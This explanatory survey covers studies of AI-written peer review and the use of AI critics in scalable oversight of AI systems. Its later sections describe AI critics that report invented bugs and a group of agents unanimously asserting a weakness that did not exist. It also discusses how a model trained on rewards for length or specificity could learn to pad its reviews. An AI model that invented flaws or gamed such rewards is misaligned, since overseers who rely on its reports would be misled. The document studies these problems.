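Conference reviewers are often short of time, so writing better reviews than theirs may not be very hard. King and Worthington chose a harder comparison, using reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on researchers' drafts before journal submission. The service asks its reviewers to read the entire paper and write at least one and a half to two pages of constructive suggestions. In a follow-up survey, 65 of 74 authors rated the quality of their human review as high or very high.

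The sample contained 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In the matched condition, it had the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools. In the tuned condition, it had a prompt written for reviewing and searched the web an average of 12.4 times per review.

GPT-5.5 then judged the reviews, so that Claude's reviews would not be graded by a model from the same company. For each paper, it first selected the relevant areas from seven: theory, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. It then ranked the human and AI reviews overall and in each relevant area, and scored each from 0 to 10. King and Worthington ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same review won both times.

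Claude's tuned review won overall in 132 of the 134 pairs, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). In the other two, the judge's choice depended on the order of the reviews. A Chinese news report, 新浪网's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), gives average scores of 8.7 for Claude and 6.0 for the experts.

The gap was especially large for figures and tables, where the experts averaged 2.95 and Claude 7.57. Many of the human reviews didn't mention the figures. The guidelines called for comprehensive reviews, so marking down these omissions is reasonable. But scoring by area favors reviews that comment on every area, so a reviewer with a stock comment for each one would benefit too.

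Claude won every comparison of comments on sources when it had web search, but only 62% when it didn't. None of the 651 identifiable references in the tuned reviews was invented. The researchers checked how Claude had used a sample of them, and in 99 of the 100 cases they could judge, the reference was relevant to the point. Pointing out a relevant paper that the authors overlooked is usually a specific criticism, so these results are better evidence than the overall scores that Claude wasn't relying on template objections.

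Three former journal editors also compared 10 pairs each without knowing who had written the reviews, and they chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. According to 新浪网, the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 87% of the time and with one another 80% of the time. GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in every pair it could decide, so the 87% is the same result as the 26 out of 30. Two editors who each picked the AI review at random 87% of the time would agree on 77% of the pairs, close to the reported 80%. The figures therefore show that the editors usually preferred the AI reviews, but little about whether they or GPT-5.5 could recognise the pairs in which the AI review was not the better one.

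### Does the AI judge favour AI writing?

Neither writing style nor length explains why GPT-5.5 rated Claude's reviews above the human ones. To test whether GPT-5.5 rates reviews higher when they sound like its own, King and Worthington had Claude rewrite the human reviews in an AI style while keeping their points. The rewritten reviews still lost every comparison, and 新浪网 reports that their average score fell slightly, from 5.93 to 5.87. Claude also won all 44 pairs in which the two reviews were about equally long.

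These checks make it unlikely that the judge simply prefers AI wording, but it may still favor the kinds of criticism that AI models make. Heng Li raises this problem, citing Baumann and colleagues' finding that AI reviewers resemble one another. If Claude and GPT-5.5 both give heavy weight to additional robustness checks, GPT-5.5 will tend to rate Claude's review higher, whatever its style. In 416 further comparisons, Claude and GPT took turns as reviewer and judge, and the AI reviews won more than 90% of the time. Swapping roles doesn't solve the problem, though, because both judges were still language models.

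The human editors also preferred the AI reviews, which is evidence against this explanation. However, they had not read the manuscripts, and Li objects that they could not properly judge a review's scientific depth without reading the paper as closely as its authors or reviewers had. They could see whether a comment mentioned a particular table, but not whether the table contained the alleged error or whether the same complaint would fit every paper on the topic.

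When King and Worthington gave GPT-5.5 the full manuscripts, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs (Dolan 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). This answers the objection for the AI judge but not for the editors.

*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) reports further criticisms from other researchers that almost all the papers were quantitative, that a language model drew up the areas for comparison, and that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' fields. If they were not, giving them the manuscripts might not have been enough, because an outsider can check whether a control group is missing but may not know that nobody in the field uses one. Erz still agrees that language models are excellent at reviewing papers and objects mainly to what King and Worthington conclude from this.

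### Accuracy does not rule out templates

King and Worthington, citing Fichtl and colleagues, note that fluent but generic reviews can receive inflated scores. To address this, they checked the reviews' statements about the papers. A model compared each statement with the manuscript, without being told who had made it, and marked it wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. The model found errors in 57 of 1,039 checks (5.5%) for Claude's reviews in the matched condition and in 152 of 956 (15.9%) for the human reviews.

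The model's checks seem to have been reliable. People went over 90 of its verdicts and agreed with 87, and in the other three the model had wrongly faulted Claude. The model also caught all 258 false statements that the researchers had planted in reviews by changing a few words.

This is strong evidence that Claude described the papers more accurately than the experts did, but much weaker evidence that its criticisms were specific, because template objections can also be accurate.

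Vague statements can lower the error rate. EconoTimes reports that statements the model could not verify stayed in the total but did not count as errors. If three of a review's 20 checkable statements are wrong, its error rate is 15%. Adding 20 statements too vague to check would lower the rate to 7.5% without making the review more accurate. Readers can't tell from the error rates alone whether this affected the comparison.

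The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study reached a less favourable result, finding AI reviewers wrong about twice as often as the best human. The definition of an error may also explain this difference, because the scientists could reject a criticism that was unfair or ignored the field's norms, even if nothing in the manuscript contradicted it. The models differed too, since Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than the three Kim and colleagues tested.

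### Studies that favour human reviewers

Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi (2026), in *How do authors want to use AI for review?*, surveyed scientists who had received both human and AI reviews of their own manuscripts. The scientists overwhelmingly preferred to use AI to check their work before submission rather than to replace human reviewers. According to Li, they rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. One of the institutions behind the survey is qed Science, which makes an AI tool for assessing research. Any commercial bias would probably favour AI, which makes the higher ratings for human reviews more credible.

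King and Worthington cite a 2026 study by Rajakumar and colleagues that compared human and ChatGPT reviews of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*. The human reviewers again did better, raising more detailed and varied substantive points. This result bears more directly on specificity than most ratings do, but a detailed and varied review can still contain template objections.

Zancanaro and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, found the opposite at a cardiology journal. Two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which were by AI, and gave the AI reviews higher scores in five of seven categories, including precision, where AI reviews averaged 1.90 and human reviews 1.44. The AI reviews averaged between 1.76 and 1.93 in every category, and their total scores varied less than half as much as those of human reviews. Such uniform ratings may mean the AI reviews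 were consistently good, or that the scale was too coarse to show their differences.

The quality of the human reviewers may explain some of the disagreement between these studies. AAAI-26 had to recruit a committee nearly three times as large as the year before, and its human reviews may have been weaker than those in Lemberger and colleagues' survey. But the rapidPeer experts were carefully chosen and well paid, and their reviews were also rated below the AI's. Differences between the AI systems probably matter too, since a chatbot with a short prompt may write very different reviews from a system with five stages and web search.

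Authors' ratings could also depend on how they have to respond to a review. Li points out that authors at AAAI-26 did not have to answer every point in the AI review, whereas most life-science journals would require this. Thirty extra comments are easier to appreciate if the author can ignore 25 of them. Authors might also rate a review badly just because it asks for more work, and Li accepts that this could distort their judgment. These pressures are a reason not to treat their ratings as a direct measure of a review's quality, although authors know their own papers better than any editor or model.

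### What AI judges miss

Fichtl and colleagues provide the clearest case of an AI judge overlooking templates. They gave GPT-5 each manuscript with a single review and asked it to rate the review's understanding of the paper, coverage, use of evidence, constructiveness and conciseness, and to give an overall score from 1 to 7. For the ICLR papers, GPT-5 rated Llama 4 Scout's reviews about as highly as the human ones, even though Llama used its most frequent stock phrasing in its reviews of 37 of the 50 papers.

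Llama did worse on another measure in the same study. It raised 22% of the concerns that human reviewers considered essential, while GPT-5 raised 46%.

An AI judge can miss template objections even if it reads carefully, because it sees only one paper at a time. A reviewer might have ten stock objections, each true of 80% of papers in a field. On an average paper, eight of the ten would be correct. They may cover the methods, the data and the writing, and each may come with a sensible suggestion. A judge that reads this review alongside the paper has good reason to rate it highly.

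King and Worthington's judge had the same limitation. It compared a human and an AI review of one paper at a time, and "specificity" was not among the seven areas. It could have preferred Claude's reviews for good reasons and still missed that Claude raised the same objections in dozens of them.

To help a judge tell specific criticisms from template objections, researchers could change its task. They could remove the paper's own names and terms from a criticism, then ask the judge which of five papers from the same subfield it was written about. The judge should usually identify the right paper from a specific criticism, provided it can follow the argument, but should do little better than the 20% expected by chance with a template objection. The reviews of the 124 rapidPeer manuscripts would suit this test because human reviews of the same papers would provide a baseline.

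## Why template objections arise and what reduces them

Researchers have suggested several reasons why AI reviewers write template objections, but have tested few of them directly. A direct test would change one suspected cause, keep everything else the same and count the template objections. Most of the evidence comes from experiments run for other purposes.

### Suspected causes

AI reviewers may learn template objections from people. A model trained on human reviews is exposed to the most common complaints thousands of times, and many of them are vague. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) report in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* that authors at a 2023 language processing conference flagged 12.9% of reviews as poor, mostly for vague, surface-level criticism.

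If this were the main cause, training a model further on human reviews should make its reviews more alike. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* reports the opposite for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The paper measures how much a model's reviews vary from one paper to the next, on a scale where 0 means every review has the same content. Llama scored 0.572, and two versions of it trained further on past conference reviews scored 0.619 and 0.637.

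*ScholarPeer* provides contrary evidence, because the models trained on past reviews had by far the lowest diversity scores, at 0.01 to 0.02. The score is 1 minus the average similarity of three reviews of the same paper by the same system. However, the two papers tested different models, and a system that generates text with little randomness will repeat itself whatever its training.

Reviews can also be varied without being specific. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* reproduces a review of a video-generation paper by a model given extra training on only official ICLR reviews. Two of the four weaknesses listed are that the paper lacks a detailed discussion of its limitations and of its potential applications, criticisms that would fit almost any paper. Researchers could test more directly whether generic training reviews cause template objections by training one model on the most specific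 human reviews and another on the most generic, then counting the template objections each one writes.

Tuning on human preferences may also contribute to template objections. People compare a model's answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This could favour familiar objections that few people would find fault with. Baumann and colleagues cite several studies in which models tuned to follow instructions produced similar texts, but they didn't test whether the tuning causes similar reviews. The results for Llama are consistent with this explanation, because the starting model had already been tuned this way and its output became more varied with further training, but training on any varied set of texts might have had the same effect. Having a model review the same papers before and after preference tuning would be more informative.

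The prompt may also contribute, since most AI reviewers get the same list of headings for every paper. The 12 models that Li and colleagues tested emphasised different faults under the same headings, so the list doesn't determine what a model criticises. But the study used only one prompt, so it couldn't measure how much influence the list had.

In *MARG*, D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's reviews from a one-line request for comments with its reviews from the longer, structured prompt that Liang and colleagues had used. Raters found similar shares of specific comments in both sets, though the structured prompt produced more very generic ones. Removing the prompt's headings evidently doesn't eliminate template objections. However, the prompts weren't the only difference, because GPT-4 received the whole paper in pieces with the one-line prompt but only the beginning with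 the structured one.

Requiring a set number of weaknesses could also lead a model to fill its list with stock objections, but this is only a suggestion so far. Shin and colleagues noticed that models list about the same number of points for every paper, but they didn't vary the number requested. Kim and colleagues allowed their agents up to five criticisms, and the agents wrote fewer on average, so models can stop before they reach a limit. Someone could test whether quotas cause template objections by asking the same model for exactly three weaknesses, for up to three, and for only those it is sure of.

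Finally, models may read long papers unevenly. They often make less use of information in the middle of a long text than at either end, and a reviewer that has absorbed little beyond the abstract and conclusion can make few specific criticisms. *ScholarPeer* provides some indirect evidence for this. Its system first extracts a paper's claims, method and evidence into a structured summary. On 200 papers, an AI judge preferred its reviews to a rival system's 85% of the time when it used the summary and 75% when it didn't. However, the summary may have helped for other reasons, and the judge rated overall quality rather than specificity. The newest models draw many of their criticisms from appendices, so they clearly don't stop reading early.

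### Training on AI-written reviews

ICLR publishes its reviews, so those written by AI can end up in the training data of later models. In September 2026, *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* reported an experiment on the effects of training on such reviews.

The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on official ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023, most of which people wrote before AI help became common. They had this model review the papers submitted to ICLR 2024. Then they trained four copies of it further on equal numbers of 2024 reviews, of which 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% were AI-written and the rest were official. All other training settings were the same.

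Each of the four models wrote three reviews of each of 2,000 papers that the researchers had kept out of the training data. The researchers turned the reviews into embeddings and calculated two measures. The first is the average distance between two reviews of the same paper, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. For the second, they combined the reviews of each paper into one embedding, e, and calculated the average embedding over all papers, ē. The spread across papers is the average of

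|e − ē|².

The original Llama scored 0.572 on this measure. The measure is more directly relevant to templates, because a reviewer who wrote the same thing about every paper would have a spread of 0.

| AI-written share of the 2024 training reviews | Distance between reviews of the same paper | Spread across papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.159 | 0.609 |
| 33% | 0.153 | 0.584 |
| 66% | 0.147 | 0.580 |
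| 100% | 0.142 | 0.579 |
| Llama 3.1 8B before any of this training | 0.075 | 0.572 |

From the first row to the fourth, reviews of the same paper became 11% less varied and reviews of different papers 5% less varied. Most of the loss across papers had already happened when AI reviews made up 33% of the training data, which matters because real training data is more likely to be a mixture than to consist entirely of AI reviews. At 100%, variety across papers was almost back down to that of the original Llama, so the AI reviews removed most of the variety that training on official reviews had added.

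The ratings also became more uniform. With official reviews only, 33.4% of the model's ratings were 6s and 20.1% were 3s. With 33% AI-written reviews, 43.3% were 6s and 8.9% were 3s. Weak papers benefited most. Among papers with an official rating of 3, the share that the model rated 5 or 6 rose from 54.7% with no AI-written reviews to 68.5% with only AI-written reviews.

The researchers then gave a second round of training to models that had first trained on a mixture with 33% AI-written reviews and to models that had first trained only on official ones. When the second round used official reviews, both groups wrote about equally varied reviews of the same paper. When it used only AI-written reviews, the reviews from models with earlier exposure were 7.9% less varied than those from the other group. Some of the damage therefore seems reversible, as long as enough human reviews are available.

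The experiment is good evidence that AI-written training reviews can cause a loss of variety, because the researchers changed only the mixture. It is weaker evidence about templates, which nobody counted. The researchers show two reviews of the video-generation paper. The model trained on official reviews named an earlier method that the paper extends and another that it should have been compared with. The model trained on AI-written reviews wrote twice that the method combined existing ones and three times that the results were "not convincing enough". This is only one example, and the researchers may have chosen it because it was striking.

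A small model with 8 billion parameters wrote the AI reviews. Reviews by a model as strong as those of late 2026 might do less harm or teach different habits. Some of the official 2024 reviews probably also involved AI, so the true share of AI reviews in the 0% condition is unknown.

The researchers also tried to restore variety without retraining. On 500 papers, they compared the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) for official reviews with those for its own reviews. The average difference gave them a direction, v. While the model wrote new reviews, they shifted its activations h a little in that direction:

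new h = h + 0.25v.

This raised the spread across papers from 0.579 to 0.585, recovering about a fifth of what the model had lost. But its reviews of the same paper became even more alike, and the distance between them fell from 0.142 to 0.132.

### Dividing the work among agents

D'Arcy and colleagues built the MARG system in an early attempt to make AI reviews more specific. It is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-4 with the same tight input limit that Liang and colleagues faced.

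MARG split the paper into pieces and gave each one to a "worker", a separate copy of GPT-4. A "leader" sent the workers questions and collected their answers. Three such groups reviewed the paper, one for its experiments, one for clarity and one for impact, and each had an "expert" with its own instructions. The expert on experiments first designed tests for the paper's claims, and its group compared them with the tests the authors had run. Without this step, GPT-4 gave generic comments on experiments and was poor at identifying missing ones. Afterwards, another group checked each comment and rewrote or removed it if it was vague or the paper already addressed it.

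Nine researchers rated the comments on papers they uploaded, without knowing which system wrote each review. The rating form defined a generic comment as one that could apply to many papers, which is close to the definition of a template objection. Raters called 60% of the comments from Liang and colleagues' method generic or very generic, compared with 29% of MARG's.

Although a smaller share of MARG's comments were generic, it gave more generic comments per paper, about five compared with about two from the older method. This is because MARG wrote 17.1 comments per paper and the older method wrote 3.9. Six of the nine raters found MARG's reviews "way too long", but raters also called 3.7 of its comments per paper good, compared with 0.3 for the older method. With so few raters, the drop in the share of generic comments from 60% to 29% could be due to chance (p = 0.08), although the rise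 in very specific comments was statistically significant.

Using several agents was not enough by itself. In an automatic test on 30 papers, D'Arcy and colleagues counted a human comment as found only if the AI's version was at least as specific. With nearly the same instructions, a single agent found 10.6% of the human comments and a group of agents found 8.5%. The full system, with its experts and final check, found 15.8%, or 11.9% without the final check. The benefit came from the tasks the agents were given, but MARG processed about 1.2 million tokens per paper, more than 150 times as many as Liang and colleagues' method, and took roughly an hour longer.

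One of MARG's comments shows how a template objection can look specific. It lists six methods that the authors had compared with their own, followed by a request for comparisons with unnamed "other state-of-the-art methods". The list shows that GPT-4 had found the right passage, but the request would fit most machine learning papers.

*ScholarPeer*, from researchers at Google, describes a system designed to supply the missing names. The system summarises a submission, then searches for related work published before the submission date and writes a short history of the subfield. A "baseline scout" looks for competing methods and datasets that the authors left out. Other agents then ask questions about the submission's novelty and soundness, and look for answers in the literature or the submission. Finally, the system writes the review using those answers and the conference's guidelines. A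 review takes about 20 model calls and ten minutes, and costs about $1.20.

The questions seem to matter most. Without them, the judge preferred the system's review to its rival's on 59% of papers, down from 85%. The share was 76% without the scout and 79% without the literature search. A reviewer that must answer a question about a particular claim before it writes has less room for stock complaints, but the judge was again rating overall quality, so these figures don't measure that effect directly.

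Search alone added little variety. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a diversity score of 0.23 without search and 0.25 with it. The full system, running on the same model, scored 0.31, and human panels scored 0.43. *ScholarPeer* suggests that each run follows a different path through the literature and so produces different questions. But the score compares reviews of the same paper, so a system that picked three new templates at random on every run would also score well. *ScholarPeer* doesn't report how similar the system's reviews of different papers are.

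### Requiring evidence

Kim and colleagues turned the instructions from their expert study into a free tool, CMU Paper Reviewer, which comments on manuscripts before submission. Like the agents in that study, the tool must support every criticism with quotations. Kim and colleagues report that 95.5% of its criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 59.8% for the Stanford Agentic Reviewer and 57.6% for OpenAIReview.

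The 95.5% is hard to reconcile with the expert study, where GPT-5.2 was given the same kind of instructions and 60.0% of its criticisms met all three standards. Better models may explain part of the difference, and different rating methods probably contribute too. The comparison between tools is more informative than the absolute score, though the tools differ in many ways besides the quotations.

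The rule also does not prevent template objections, as the expert study showed. Measuring its effect would require running the same model with and without the rule and counting the template objections in each case.

### Helping human reviewers

AI can also comment on the reviews that people write. Thakkar and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, which received 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers. They selected about half of the reviews to receive private feedback an hour after submission. Reviewers could ignore the feedback, and authors never saw it.

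The system used five copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two looked for vague comments, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. A third merged their suggestions, a fourth removed those that were wrong or nitpicking, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. The system could ask reviewers to be more precise, but its instructions didn't allow it to add new criticisms. It found nothing to improve in 12% of the selected reviews.

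Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Thakkar and colleagues estimate that reviewers adopted 12,222 of the 69,836 suggestions, or about one in six. Across all selected reviews, the effect on length was only 14 words. Authors wrote 6% longer replies, perhaps because they had more to respond to.

Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues chose these reviews from reviewers who adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received, so the result doesn't apply to every review that received feedback. It also doesn't show how many vague comments remained.

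The reproduced revisions differ in quality. One reviewer had complained that three theorems relied on a strong assumption. After the feedback, the reviewer named two earlier papers that went beyond this assumption and pointed to an appendix in one of them. These additions made the comment specific, and they came from the reviewer's knowledge of the field, which the feedback had prompted but not supplied. Another reviewer had objected that a paper on "visual memory" covered only image classification, and then pasted in the system's suggested questions about how the approach might work for object detection or segmentation. Those questions mention the paper's topic but would fit many papers on classifying images.

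The ICML 2026 trial, described in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, tested two policies on reviewers' use of AI rather than a particular tool. One banned language models entirely. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to find strengths and weaknesses. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers moved a random 10% to the ban.

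The policy made almost no difference to scores or acceptance. Reviews of papers outside the ban were 7% longer, and area chairs rated these reviews 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. In a second comparison, the organisers randomly assigned reviewers to the policies and compared reviews of the same 940 papers. Reviewers who could use AI also wrote slightly more here, but the area chairs' ratings showed no difference in quality.

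Many reviewers broke the rules, so the trial's result isn't evidence that AI has no effect on reviews. In a sample of reviews, a detector classed 48.2% of those by people randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% of those by people assigned to the other policy. The trial also didn't measure whether criticisms were specific.

In an experiment set up in 2026, NeurIPS assigns volunteers to review without AI, with open-ended help from a model, or with more structured help. Area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which kind they are reading. The conference will log all messages between reviewers and the model, according to NeurIPS's *AI reviewing experiment*. Researchers could use these logs to trace a template objection to the model or to the person.

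### Whether rewarding specificity would help

Developers could reward AI reviewers for specific criticism during training, but this might replace template objections with detailed criticism that hardly matters.

The ratings in D'Arcy and colleagues' study show both the appeal and the limits of such a reward. Among accurate comments, raters called 57% of the specific ones good, compared with 19% of the generic ones. But even among fully accurate and very specific comments, they called only 59% good. Although 71% of MARG's comments were specific, only about 22% were good, and nearly half were bad.

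The link between specificity and usefulness may also be weaker than it appears from these figures. D'Arcy and colleagues point out that raters may see a comment as more specific because it is right. For example, a rater may find "There is only one baseline" generic if the paper has five baselines, but observant if it has one.

Raters can also mistake length for quality. In the ICML trial, an extra 1,000 characters was associated with a rating 0.20 points higher, and adjusting for length halved the gap between the two policies. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* cites an earlier experiment in which Goldberg and colleagues lengthened reviews without adding useful information, and evaluators rated the longer versions higher. Longer reviews may also be better, but that can't fully explain their higher ratings. A model trained on such ratings could learn to add unnecessary detail.

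Suppose a reviewer can either spend an hour checking whether a proof is valid or list 20 inconsistent symbols. If every specific criticism earns a point, listing the symbols earns 20 points and finding a flaw in the proof earns one. Scoring reviews by the average specificity of their criticisms would remove the incentive to write a long list, but a review with one inconsistent symbol would still score as well as a review with one fatal flaw.

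A safer reward would count a criticism only if it is specific, correct and important, and would limit how many the reviewer can make. Thakkar and colleagues used a similar safeguard when they had one copy of Claude delete nitpicking suggestions. But importance is hard to judge. In Kim and colleagues' study, two scientists in the right field agreed on a criticism's significance only 60% of the time, so a reward based on one person's judgment would be noisy. Developers could instead reward criticisms that lead authors to change their papers, but this would also reward trivial criticisms, because authors readily fix small errors such as an inconsistent symbol.

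## AI critics in the oversight of AI systems

Authors can usually recognise and ignore a template objection to their own paper, but recognising one is much harder for someone judging work they don't fully understand. As AI systems write longer programs and do more research, people will often be unable to check the results unaided. Researchers call methods that could help them "scalable oversight". In one such method, an AI critic points out flaws in an AI system's work and a person judges the criticism. This depends on judging a criticism being easier than finding a flaw. For example, finding a wrong line in a long program may take a day, but confirming the error may take only minutes once the critic has pointed it out.

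### Early AI critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) gave people evaluating summaries a set of criticisms written by a language model. With this help, people found more flaws at every level of severity, though the increase was largest for minor ones. They edited only 15.3% of the model's criticisms they used. They took slightly longer than people without help because they had more flaws to write down. The model had learned from criticisms by the same group of people, so the gain probably came from greater care rather than superior knowledge.

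People who had the model's help also rated the answers lower. This is an improvement if the ratings of bad answers fell more than those of good ones, but a critic that found fault with everything would lower ratings too.

Two years later, OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write comments on code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested such critics on code in which language models had made real errors. Evaluators preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases, and the critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called "flawless", even though most of those tasks didn't involve code.

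However, the critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead people into mistakes. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

A critic that reports every suspicion will catch more real bugs but also raise more false alarms, while one that reports only what it is sure of will miss some bugs. A critic can also present a real but trivial problem as serious.

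### False alarms in newer work

In some fields, false alarms now seem to be a bigger problem than missed bugs. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of RTL, code that describes digital circuits. The models rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict helped more than any other change. The models saw each module in isolation and had no simulator, so engineers could probably get better results in practice.

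False alarms take time to check. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, permanently closed its reward programme for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. Those reports came from strangers hoping for a reward, so an AI critic that the developers had chosen and tested should do better. But even in ordinary code review, according to *ConceptRM* (2026), junior programmers may accept invented problems because the comments sound authoritative, while senior programmers spend considerable effort disproving them.

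*PRISM* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of research papers, reports more favourable results. One AI reviewer, Reviewer2, found 64.4% of the critical flaws, while human reviewers found 31.1%. The flaws that AI and human reviewers invented were all minor. This doesn't hold for circuits, where a reviewer that rejects a correct design has in effect invented a critical flaw.

### How much an objection should change someone's mind

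Bayes' rule gives the probability that a piece of work is flawed after a critic has objected to it:

P(flawed | objection) = P(flawed) × P(objection | flawed) / [P(flawed) × P(objection | flawed) + P(sound) × P(objection | sound)].

Work is "flawed" here if it has a flaw serious enough to matter. P(objection | flawed) is how often the critic raises the objection against flawed work, and P(objection | sound) is how often it does so against sound work.

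Llama 4 Scout used its most common stock phrasing in reviews of 37 of 50 papers, or 74%. Suppose a critic raises an objection this often against both flawed and sound work, and the overseer (the person judging the work) starts with a 50% suspicion that the work is flawed. After hearing the objection, the overseer should have a suspicion of

(0.5 × 0.74) / (0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.74) = 50%.

The objection has changed nothing. Now suppose the critic raises a different objection against 60% of flawed work and 20% of sound work. The suspicion rises to

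(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 75%.

If the critic doesn't raise this second objection, the suspicion falls to 33%, so its silence is informative too. The suspicion would stay at 50% if the critic didn't raise the template objection.

How far an objection raises the suspicion depends on the starting suspicion and on the ratio of the two rates, not their size. An objection that the critic raises against 6% of flawed work and 2% of sound work also lifts a 50% suspicion to 75%, but it comes up much less often. If only one piece of work in ten is flawed, an objection with the 60% and 20% rates raises the suspicion to just 25%, so three out of four objections are false alarms. A critic that seems reliable on a test set in which half the work is flawed may therefore be tiresome when most of the work is sound.

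The calculation assumes that the overseer knows both rates, and the 60% and 20% are invented for illustration. Developers could estimate the real rates by giving the critic matched pairs of flawed and sound work. *RTLReviewBench* recommends measuring both kinds of error on matched items and using real defects where possible, because artificial defects hid some of the bugs that the reviewers missed.

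Specific wording doesn't guarantee a good ratio. A critic could describe a different, detailed, imaginary bug in every sound program it reads. None of these objections would be a template, but because the critic always reports a bug, the fact that it reported one wouldn't help anyone tell whether the program was sound.

A specific objection is more useful to the overseer, however, because it is easier to check. Anyone could compare the delay that Gemini found in the wireless patch's code with the measurement rate in the paper. If the objection is that a paper "needs stronger baselines", the overseer has to work out which baselines exist, whether they suit the problem and whether they would change the result.

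*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) supports this reasoning. In debate, an older oversight method, AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides which is right. The paper's method instead has them work together to reduce a complicated disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify. This helped most when the judge was much weaker than the AI systems.

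Letting the critic say that nothing is wrong may also help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposes a solution and another can agree or disagree with it before the judge decides. An objection from a critic that often agrees is more informative than one from a critic that has to list three weaknesses every time.

Overseers still have to look at the work itself, because a detailed critique can steer their judgment. In a study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated an ICLR 2025 paper based on the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original ICLR reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One of the four consulted the manuscript and raised a concern that the critique might be biased. A study of one paper and four raters is weak evidence, but people who start from the same list of problems are likely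 to reach similar verdicts, whether or not the list is right.

### Several similar critics

An overseer who doesn't trust one critic can consult several. Suppose n critics each score a piece of work, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two critics have a correlation of r. The average of their scores is then as accurate as the average from this many independent critics:

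n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

This effective number is n when r is 0, and 1 when r is 1. In Baumann and colleagues' controlled test, AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49. At r = 0.49, three critics count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.49), or about 1.5. Ten count as about 1.8, and adding more critics can't raise the effective number above about 2.

Using 0.49 is somewhat pessimistic. The formula requires the correlation between the critics' errors, but their scores also correlate because some papers are better than others. If a fifth of the variation in scores came from real differences in quality, the errors would have a correlation of 0.36 and three critics would count as about 1.7 independent ones. The formula also assumes that every pair of critics is equally correlated, but two versions of one model are probably more correlated than models from different companies.

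Looking for flaws also differs from averaging scores because only one critic needs to notice each flaw. In Kim and colleagues' data, one AI reviewer raised 36.3% of the best human criticisms and three together raised 59.2%. Two fully independent reviewers with the same individual rate would have raised 59.4%, so by this rough estimate the three AI reviewers raised about as many as two independent ones would.

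*Refute-or-Promote* reports an extreme case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, unanimously agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, contained a serious weakness. They believed it had a padding oracle, which lets an attacker decrypt messages by watching how a program responds to altered ones. A single empirical test showed that the weakness did not exist.

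*RTLReviewBench* advises teams to combine different models, or to run a simulation when reviewers disagree, rather than ask one model repeatedly. Simulating only the disputed cases would not have exposed the imaginary OpenSSL weakness, because none of the agents disputed it. Overseers would also need to test some of the claims that every critic accepts.

### Judging AI safety research

AI companies want AI systems to do more AI safety research, and someone has to decide which of the systems' proposals to pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge such proposals the way experienced researchers do. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal in 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

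To build the test, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test includes only pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart after the discussion while reporting strong confidence. Scores from researchers outside that discussion favoured the same proposal 77% of the time.

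Without this selection, and before the discussions, the researchers chose the same proposal 53% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. The 77% therefore applies to relatively clear cases. It may also favor the researchers, because they could discuss the proposals and the models couldn't. But the researchers weren't working at their best either, because they had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion.

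The models scored between about 41% and 60%, each with a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. Only Fable 5 beat chance by more than that margin, and only narrowly. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer. Some failures had little to do with research judgment. For example, swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

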